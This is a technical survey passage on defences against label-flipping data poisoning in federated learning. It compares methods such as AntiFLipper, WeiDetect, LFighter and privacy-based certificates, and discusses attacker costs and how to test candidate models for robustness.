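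*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence built on this signal. In each round, a protected program on each client tests the shared model on the client's own labels and sends the accuracy to the server. Every client starts with a trust score of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of clients. The server squares the difference between a client's accuracy and the average, then multiplies it by 0.1. It adds the result to the client's trust score if the client's accuracy was above average and subtracts it if the accuracy was below. It then rescales the scores to sum to one and uses them as weights when it averages the clients' models. From the third round on, the server counts the rounds in which each client's trust score is below 0.0005 and permanently excludes a client after the sixth.

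Squaring the difference makes the defence much less sensitive to lightly corrupted clients. With 100 clients, the initial trust is 0.01. In the worked example, a client that flips 20% of its labels loses about 0.0032 per round, so the server would exclude it within about ten rounds. A client in the attack where half of the clients flip 2% loses about 0.000009 per round and would last for more than 1,000 rounds. An honest client whose accuracy was always five points below average would be out after about 45. (These figures ignore chance variation.)

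Rahman and colleagues tested only one combination of client share and label share, in which 40% of clients flipped all their labels by swapping classes in pairs, such as 0 with 1. They used 100 clients on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. In the runs they checked, the server identified every malicious client within 9 to 18 rounds and excluded no honest ones. This is close to the easiest case for the method, because a good model's predictions will differ from nearly all of a malicious client's labels.

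They also found that the shared model's accuracy did not drop noticeably when clients tested it on only a tenth of their data. Testing on less data would matter more against partial flipping, because with 50 examples instead of 500, the standard error rises to 3.1 points and the 19 standard errors in the top row of the table fall to about 6.

The method has no fixed limit on the share of malicious clients. Rahman and colleagues derive that (1 − *c*) times the accuracy gap between honest and malicious clients must exceed the error from sampling and from variation among honest clients. The gap exists only if the model has learned mostly correct labels. If 60% of clients swapped the same pairs of classes, the model would probably learn the swapped labels, and the server would start to exclude the honest clients. If 60% of clients flipped only 2% of their labels, the model would still be mostly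 right, but the gap would be too small to detect.

Rahman and colleagues used a Dirichlet parameter of 1 for heterogeneous clients, a milder setting than the 0.1 and 0.01 at which Peng and colleagues saw robust rules lose accuracy. They acknowledge that an honest client with very unusual data or poor labels may look the same as a malicious one. Their defence also requires that clients can't alter the accuracy they report, which the server would have to ensure with secure hardware or a similar safeguard.

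### Testing clients' models on the server

A server with its own labelled data doesn't need such reports. FLTrust uses this data to compare the directions of updates, and *WeiDetect* (Sameera, Vinod and colleagues, 2025), a defence for intrusion detection, uses it to test each client's model.

The model's accuracy on a client's labels falls in proportion to the flip share ℓ, but a model trained on those labels may still be accurate if only a minority are wrong. In the forest experiment by Muallem and colleagues, flipping 20% of a client's labels lowered the accuracy of its own forest by only 0.14 percentage points, so a server testing that forest on clean data could easily miss the attack. When the server averages model parameters, small shifts that such a test misses can add up across many clients.

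WeiDetect gives each client's model an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks the model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. The server fits a Weibull distribution to the scores, calculates each client's value on the cumulative curve, and keeps a fixed number of clients with the highest values. Since the cumulative curve always rises with the score, this selects the same clients as keeping those with the highest F1 scores. The distribution would matter only if the server used it to decide how many clients to keep.

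Sameera and colleagues varied the flip share, which is unusual. Three of their 20 clients (15%) were malicious, and each poisoned between 10% and 50% of its samples. The overall flip rate was between 1.5% and 7.5% if all clients held the same amount of data and these percentages refer to all of a client's data. The percentages could instead refer only to the attacked class, which would make the overall rate lower. The table shows the shared model's F1 score, in per cent, when the attackers mislabelled one class in a dataset of encrypted and anonymised network traffic. FLAME is a defence that clusters clients' models and clips their weights.

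| Samples flipped per malicious client | WeiDetect | Krum | FLAME | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.2 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 84.7 |
| 30% | 89.2 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| 50% | 88.7 | 76.3 | 72.5 | 73.0 |

WeiDetect's advantage grows with the flip share. At 50%, it kept recall for the attacked class at about 73%, while recall under the other defences was zero. At 10%, it was hardly better than Krum or FLAME. Sameera and colleagues don't give results for plain averaging under label flipping, so it is hard to tell how much damage the attack does without a defence. They also report the quality of the shared model but not how many malicious clients the server removed. The share of malicious clients was always 15%, so the overall flip rate rose with the flip share.

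One defence that screens clients assumes that at least two thirds of them are honest. It was tested on clients with quite different data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.4), and it deliberately removes weak honest models along with malicious ones. This can raise overall accuracy, but the server may lose the only client with examples of a rare attack. The server's test data could also make light corruption harder to detect, because it contains only examples that a model already classifies correctly with more than 90% confidence, and a model's answers on such examples are usually the last to change.

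Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, test models on each class separately. The server gives more weight to classes on which the shared model does badly, and keeps the clients whose models do best on those classes. In a preliminary test of existing rules, five of 20 clients relabelled fives as eights. The rules withstood the attack when clients had similar data, but not when their data differed. Testing by class makes a targeted attack easier to see than measuring overall accuracy does, but an honest client that has no fives will also do badly on fives.

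### Gradients for the attacked classes

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the defence later known as LFighter. It looks for signs of targeted flipping in the updates, so it needs neither clean data nor accuracy reports.

The last layer of a classifier has one output unit, or neuron, for each class. With the usual loss function, the gradient at each neuron is the probability that the model gives to the class, minus one if the class matches the label. Suppose a model looks at an image of a seven and gives it a 90% chance of being a seven and a 5% chance of being a one:

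| Label on the image | Gradient at the neuron for 7 | Gradient at the neuron for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| 1 (flipped) | +0.90 | −0.95 |

The two labels pull these two neurons in opposite directions but have the same effect on the other eight. If a client relabels a fraction *a* of its sevens, the two neurons' average gradients over all its sevens are *a* − 0.10 and 0.05 − *a*. The difference from an honest client is therefore proportional to *a*, at least for a single training step.

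This difference is hard to see in a large network's complete update because most of the parameters lie outside the last layer. Jebreel and colleagues trained a network with 11 million parameters on one client's photographs, first with correct labels and then with cats relabelled as dogs. The angle between the two complete updates was only 0.41 degrees, but it was 115 degrees for the parameters connected to the cat and dog output neurons.

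LFighter finds the two neurons with the largest gradients and sorts the clients into two clusters by their gradients at those neurons. It excludes one cluster, chosen by a score that combines how small and how tightly grouped each cluster is. If each client holds only one class, LFighter uses a different method that allows many clusters, so the server first needs to find out how different the clients' data are.

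Jebreel and colleagues varied the client share from 0% to 50%, but each malicious client always relabelled its entire source class. The flip share is therefore about 10% for similar clients with ten equally common classes, and about 50% for film reviews relabelled from positive to negative, if the two kinds are equally common. LFighter remained effective at every client share with similar and moderately different clients, and also when each client held one digit. The experiments don't show what happens when *a* is small and the two clusters begin to overlap.

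The assumption about honest clients applies to each class separately. At most half of the clients with source-class examples may be malicious. When each client holds only one class, the attackers must instead be fewer than the honest clients that hold the target class. In the one-digit experiment, only ten of the 100 clients had sevens, so four malicious clients made up 4% of the federation but 40% of the clients with sevens.

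LFighter did worse in later tests on heterogeneous data. On CIFAR-10, Rahman and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 70.0% with similar clients to 64.6% with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, while AntiFLipper's fell only from 70.1% to 68.2%. However, their attackers swapped all ten classes, and LFighter looks for one source class and one target class. When Peng and colleagues tested very different clients, LFighter was almost eight points less accurate than plain averaging even with no labels flipped. This may be because LFighter sorts clients into two clusters and always excludes one cluster, even when every client is honest.

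*FedNIA* (2025), which also screens clients' models on the server, explicitly assumes that malicious clients are a minority. So, like the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, it does not cover an attack in which 60% of clients flip 2% of their labels.

### Correcting labels instead of excluding clients

Even when a defence correctly identifies the corrupted clients, excluding them can be a poor response to an attack spread across many clients. Suppose there are 100 clients with 500 examples each, and 1% of all labels are flipped, giving 500 wrong labels. If 5% of clients flipped 20% of their labels, excluding those clients removes all the wrong labels and discards 2,000 correct ones. If half of the clients flipped 2% of their labels, excluding them also removes all the wrong labels but discards 24,500 correct ones, almost half of the data.

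Label correction tries to remove only the wrong labels. A simple version treats every label that disagrees with the model as suspect. In the worked example, this catches more than 99% of flipped labels whatever the flip share, because it checks each example separately and doesn't depend on whether the client is unusual. But it is less precise when a client has flipped few labels. A client that has flipped 100 of its 500 labels has about 119 suspect labels, of which 83% are flipped. A client that has flipped ten has about 34 suspect labels, of which 29% are flipped. Most of the rest are correct labels on difficult examples, which are particularly important for training the model.

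*FedRG* (2026) criticises a common form of this approach, which keeps the examples with a small loss (the model's error). A deep network eventually memorises wrong labels, so the loss on those examples falls too, while difficult examples with correct labels may keep a large loss. *FedRG* proposes separating clean examples from noisy ones using the geometry of the network's features (the values it computes from an input before choosing a class).

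*FedSIR* (2026) combines client screening with relabelling. It finds the main directions in which the features of each class vary and uses them to identify clients with clean labels. It then compares the other clients' examples with the clean clients' directions. If the features of an image labelled "cat" fit the clean clients' dogs much better, the method can relabel the image as a dog.

In a fully spread attack, no client is clean. A client with 1% random flips would probably still be a good enough reference, because so few wrong labels hardly change the main directions. Flips concentrated on one kind of example are a harder problem. In the earlier example, an attacker flipped half of the labels on one supplier's emails at every office, so no office had a reliable majority to correct them from.

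The server doesn't have the examples, so the correction has to run on the clients. This works well for an honest client with poor labels, such as a hospital whose records contain coding errors or an office whose staff didn't notice that someone had altered the labels. It may also work on a malicious client that can change its data but not its software, if the server includes the correction in the training program. Farhadkhani and colleagues make the same assumption when they have each client trim its own gradients. If the attacker controls the software, the server can't be sure that the client corrected anything, and must instead limit or exclude the client's update.

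### Certificates for clients and certificates for samples

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that an attack up to some size can't change a model's prediction. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives such guarantees from differential privacy, which adds random noise to training so that no single contribution has much effect on the result.

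Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one contribution can multiply the probability of any set of outcomes by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually requires more noise. A contribution can be all of one client's data or a single example, and this choice determines whether the certificate covers a number of corrupted clients or a number of corrupted examples.

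For client-level privacy, the server shortens any update longer than a set limit and adds noise to the total. Because this training is random, Xie and colleagues average the model's confidence in each class over many training runs. Let $F_A$ be the average confidence in the most likely class for some input and $F_B$ the average for the next most likely. The most likely class stays the same as long as the number of malicious clients is below

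$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

On MNIST, Xie and colleagues divided images of zeros and ones among 200 similar clients. They could certify robustness against at most about four malicious clients, or 2%, at an ε of about 0.63. Putting their ε and δ into the formula gives a *K* of 3.4 when the two confidences are 99% and 1%, and 4.5 when the model is completely certain. More noise lowers ε but also makes the model less confident, so beyond a certain point stronger privacy reduces the number of malicious clients covered by the certificate.

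The same formula applies to example-level privacy, with *K* limiting the number of corrupted examples. Here the clients add the noise themselves, so the certificate holds only if malicious clients follow the training procedure, as label flippers do. A client-level certificate also covers attackers who send arbitrary updates.

The table assumes 200 clients with 500 examples each. It compares a certificate that covers up to four corrupted clients with one that covers up to 100 corrupted examples.

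| Attack | Labels flipped | Four-client certificate | 100-example certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clients flip 500 each | 2,000 | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 clients flip 50 each | 100 | Covered | Covered |
| 100 clients flip 1 each | 100 | Not covered | Covered |
| 10 clients flip 100 each | 1,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| 100 clients flip 10 each | 1,000 | Not covered | Not covered |

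A client-level certificate can cover thousands of wrong labels in a few clients but not five wrong labels in five different clients. An example-level certificate gives the same protection wherever the wrong labels are, but it is hard to make it cover a useful number of them. To cover about 100 examples with confidences of 99% and 1% and a δ of 0.00001, ε would have to be about 0.023, and the noise this requires could easily destroy the model's confidence. Neither certificate covers the last two rows, although their overall flip rate is only 1%.

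Converting one type of certificate into the other doesn't help much. A client-level guarantee also holds for single examples with the same ε, but an example-level guarantee becomes much weaker when extended to all of a client's data. For a client with 500 examples, ε grows by a factor of 500.

Xie and colleagues also bound how much an attack can reduce the attacker's loss, which measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants. If δ is negligible, each additional malicious client can reduce this loss by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 1.9 when ε is 0.63. This bound always improves with stronger privacy, unlike the guarantee for predictions.

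When Xie and colleagues made the data differ more between clients, the model became less confident, and they could certify its predictions against fewer malicious clients. Their method also takes a lot of computation, since they trained 1,000 models to estimate the average confidences, and repeated training weakens the privacy guarantee.

Another approach trains hundreds of shared models on different subsets of the clients and takes a majority vote. If each model uses 10 of 200 clients, about 60% of the models contain no malicious client when 5% of clients are malicious, but only about 0.1% do when 50% are. The vote then includes almost no clean models, even if each malicious client has flipped only one label.

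## Choosing a model and a defence for an uncertain attack

Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that if some models suffer more from spread attacks and others from concentrated ones, a designer could use their results to choose a model that suits the expected attack. They add that a designer whose defences catch one kind of attack better could choose a model that withstands the other.

The suggestion depends on three premises:

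- The designer can predict how attackers will divide their flips, or at least which division the defences will miss.
- A model that withstood that kind of attack in a published experiment will also withstand it on the designer's own data.
- The model's advantage under attack is worth more than any accuracy it gives up when nobody attacks.

### What each kind of attack costs

An attacker needs money or effort to control each extra client. Flipping more labels on a client the attacker already controls takes almost none of either, but it makes that client easier to notice.

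Suppose a federation has 1,000 clients with 500 labels each, and an attacker can compromise 20 clients. If the server doesn't screen clients, the attacker can flip all 10,000 of their labels, which is 2% of the total. If the server removes every client that has flipped more than 20% of its labels, the attacker can flip only 2,000 labels without losing clients. To flip 10,000 under this rule, the attacker would need to compromise 100 clients, five times as many.

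Real screening is less exact. If a client with flip share ℓ escapes detection with probability *s*(ℓ), the average number of wrong labels that reach the model is proportional to ℓ × *s*(ℓ). If *s* falls linearly from 100% for an honest client to zero for one that flips every label, the attacker does best with a flip share of 50%. This gives the designer some basis for forecasting the attack, because the attacker's budget limits *c* and the defence limits ℓ. But the forecast fails for attackers who misjudge the defence and for honest clients that mislabel data by mistake.

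The price of a client depends heavily on how the attacker obtains it. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a physical device costs about $25, and a model poisoner must then also break into it. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, consider attackers who instead enrol fake clients at $1 each. An attacker could add 850 fake clients to 3,400 honest ones and control 20% of the federation for $850. A spread attack is affordable at that price, but only if the service lets almost anyone enrol. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a provider who can't keep out fake accounts should fix that before using federated learning.

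An attacker can also give each malicious client more data. In one CIFAR-10 test, Shejwalkar and colleagues gave a malicious client 50,000 mislabelled images, while honest clients held about 50 each. With one such client in 1,000, *c* was only 0.1%, but about half of all the images were mislabelled. Accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%, partly because the server used few clients per round and so rarely selected the malicious one. As a simple defence, they recommend limiting how much data each client can contribute, which would block this attack.

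### Millions of phones and five hospitals

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues pointed out that some attacks in the literature required the attacker to control 25% of clients. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. Even their own limit of 0.1% for data poisoning would mean a million phones, which would cost $25 million to buy at their price of $25 each. They add that anyone who could control 10% or more of the clients, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably control the server too.

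*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, higher figure, calling 1% to 10% practical if the server selects clients at random. The researchers chose this range for their experiments and did not derive it from observed attacks. They simulated 100 clients, so the smallest share they could test was 1%, or a single client. In a network of a billion phones, the same range would mean 10 million to 100 million devices.

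A large share of the clients is hard to obtain, and random selection also makes it hard to use. Chen and colleagues consider a server that draws 10 of 100 clients per round. To have a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the 10 in a given round, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100.

If attackers control only 0.1% of a network of phones with similar amounts of data, very few labels are wrong. The split between *c* and ℓ then hardly matters for overall accuracy, and the designer can choose the model that is best without an attack. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) found that even model poisoning had no effect on plain averaging in a large simulation with data from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. A targeted attack on a rare class is still a concern, since a few phones may hold much of that class.

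In a consortium of five hospitals, a single malicious member is 20% of the clients. An overall flip rate of 8% requires one hospital to flip 40% of its labels, two to flip 20% each, or all five to flip 8% each. All of these rates are high enough to matter, and the designer can't dismiss them on the grounds that a botnet is expensive.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider deliberate attacks by such organisations unlikely, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. They instead tested what happens when malicious customers or patients give the organisations false data. They simulated 50 organisations and either spread the malicious users evenly among them or concentrated them in a few. Neither arrangement did noticeable damage, even with plain averaging. This result is less reassuring for a federation of five hospitals, where corrupting all the data at one hospital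 affects 20% of the clients, compared with 2% in a federation of 50.

Mistakes may be a greater danger to the hospitals than attacks. A coding error at one hospital would resemble a concentrated attack, while a fault in labelling software that all five use would resemble a spread attack with *c* at 100%. Comparing the hospitals would not reveal the shared fault. The designer can find out which suppliers the hospitals share, and this is a better basis for a forecast than guessing what an unknown attacker might prefer.

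### Whether a model's weakness carries over

The MNIST results are weak evidence about how the same models would behave on hospital records. Bhatnagar and colleagues used one dataset, divided at random. Perceptrons in the Raspberry Pi experiment had the opposite weakness.

Results on MNIST may also be unreliable because a model may withstand an attack on such an easy dataset with little help from the defence. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% used only MNIST, which they describe as intrinsically robust. About half of the papers used IID data, which is easier to defend. The same doubts apply to comparisons between models.

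Chen and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on six datasets of images, text and tables. Under idealised conditions, several attacks worked on almost every dataset. Results varied much more between datasets when the server selected clients at random and the clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. One attack that splits its trigger among several clients did badly at every level of poisoning on Texas100, a tabular dataset with 100 classes. On Purchase100, which is also tabular with 100 classes, it did well at one level but not consistently, and more poisoning didn't always make it stronger. Plain label flipping may behave differently, but these results give no reason to expect it to work more consistently across datasets.

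The type of data may also limit the designer's choice of model. Chen and colleagues use perceptrons for tables, convolutional networks for images and transformers (the type of network behind current language models) for text. A hospital consortium that needs to read scans is unlikely to consider logistic regression, even if it withstands spread attacks well.

### A choice between two models

A designer choosing between two models needs to compare their accuracy under the same attack. The dominance curves compare one model's accuracy under two attacks, so they would not be enough to make this choice even if a model's weakness carried over perfectly. In the MNIST experiment with 100 clients and no attack, the perceptron was 6.5 points more accurate than logistic regression. A designer who fears spread attacks, the more harmful kind for the perceptron, should still prefer the perceptron unless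 such an attack lowers its accuracy by at least 6.5 points more than it lowers that of logistic regression.

The accuracies in the next table are invented. Both attacks flip 8% of all labels. In the concentrated attack, 10% of clients flip 80% of their labels. In the spread attack, 40% of clients flip 20% of theirs.

| | No attack | Concentrated attack | Spread attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 92% | 80% |
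| Model B | 90% | 82% | 86% |

Let *a* be the probability of an attack and *q* the probability that an attack, if it happens, is spread. Model A's expected accuracy exceeds model B's by

$$6(1-a) + a(10 - 16q)$$

percentage points. If an attack is certain, A is the better choice unless *q* is above 62.5%. If every attack is spread, A is still better unless the probability of an attack is above 50%. The six points that A gains whenever nobody attacks are hard to outweigh.

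A designer who considers only the worst case would choose B, whose lowest accuracy is 82% compared with A's 80%. But if the probability of an attack is 10% and both kinds are equally likely, choosing B lowers expected accuracy from 95.0% to 89.4%. That could be sensible if the system becomes unsafe at 81%, but rarely otherwise.

#### An attacker who knows the model

An attacker who knows which model the designer chose would use the spread attack against A and the concentrated attack against B. Because *q* then depends on the choice of model, the designer can't treat it as a fixed forecast. Against this attacker, the expected accuracies are 96 − 16*a* for A and 90 − 8*a* for B, so B is better only if the probability of an attack, *a*, is above 75%.

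If the attacker can't find out which model is in use, the designer could choose at random, with a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of B. Expected accuracy would then be 84.5% under either attack, which is better than the worst case for either model alone. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that an attacker who only changes data can't see the model, and one of their attacks became weaker when the attacker had to guess the model's architecture. But an attacker who breaks into a client's software can see which model is in use.

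#### Equal cost instead of equal flip rate

The table compares the attacks at the same overall rate, which favours the spread attack because it needs four times as many clients to reach that rate. If the attacker can control only 10% of the clients and has each flip 20% of its labels, the overall rate falls to 2%. If model A is 94% accurate under this smaller attack, its worst case becomes the concentrated attack, at 92%, and A is the better choice by every criterion.

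Screening clients has the opposite effect. If the server reliably removes heavily corrupted clients and never excludes honest ones, only the spread attack remains, and B is better if the probability of that attack is above 50%. Choosing a model for the attacks that defences miss makes most sense in this case. But honest clients often differ enough that the defence itself does harm, and Peng and colleagues found that plain averaging can then do better than robust rules.

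Many federated systems have no defence. Chen and colleagues list nine federated platforms from companies and other industry groups, and only two of them offer robust aggregation. Some platforms also support secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update, so the server can't use individual updates to screen clients.

### Testing the candidates

A designer who still wants to compare models for robustness should test them on data close to the real task. Such a test needs more than the grid of client shares and flip shares that Bhatnagar and colleagues used:

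1. **Use the planned training procedure.** Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of defence papers used FedSGD. With similar clients and plain averaging, FedSGD would hide any difference between splits, so the test should use the planned number of local steps and the planned sampling of clients.
2. **Measure clean accuracy first.** Each candidate needs a baseline with the defence off and another with it on, since the defence may lower accuracy even when nobody attacks.
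3. **Vary *c* and ℓ separately.** The grid should include balanced attacks, and the tester should record the rule for choosing wrong labels.
4. **Compare mirror pairs.** A second comparison should hold the attacker's cost fixed instead of the overall flip rate.
5. **Change which clients are malicious.** When clients hold different amounts or kinds of data, the tester should recalculate the overall rate from the number of flipped labels and repeat each attack with different clients.
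6. **Repeat each run with several random seeds.** If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, eight independent runs of each attack give the difference between them a standard error of one point. Using the same seeds for both attacks may reduce this further.
7. **Let the attacker adapt to the defence.** Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates. It discarded most malicious updates when each attacker used slightly more mislabelled examples than an average honest client's total of about 24, but accepted most of them when each attacker used about ten.

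How accuracy is measured also matters. Shejwalkar and colleagues record the best accuracy in any round, which can hide an attack that damages only some rounds. Chen and colleagues instead recommend reporting the average and standard deviation over the last 10% of rounds. Khan and colleagues also recommend reporting results for each class and each client, because overall accuracy can be high even when the model works badly for one hospital.

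For five hospitals, client shares and flip shares of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% give 25 combinations, including ten mirror pairs. There are 31 possible sets of malicious hospitals, so testing each set at each flip share takes 155 attacks. Adding a clean baseline and running everything on eight seeds, with and without the defence, takes about 2,500 runs per model. This is manageable for a small model. For a larger one, the designer could roughly halve the number of runs by leaving out attacks by three or four hospitals, which are less plausible than a fault at one hospital or in software that all five share.

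The same grid would not work for phones. The counterpart to 0.1% of phones flipping all their labels is every phone flipping 0.1% of its labels, but the fewest a phone with 50 examples can flip is one label, or 2%. A more useful test would fix the share of malicious phones at a few realistic values, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and vary only the share of labels each malicious phone flips and the amount of data it holds.

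If the candidates' order under attack changes from one seed to another, the designer should choose by clean accuracy.
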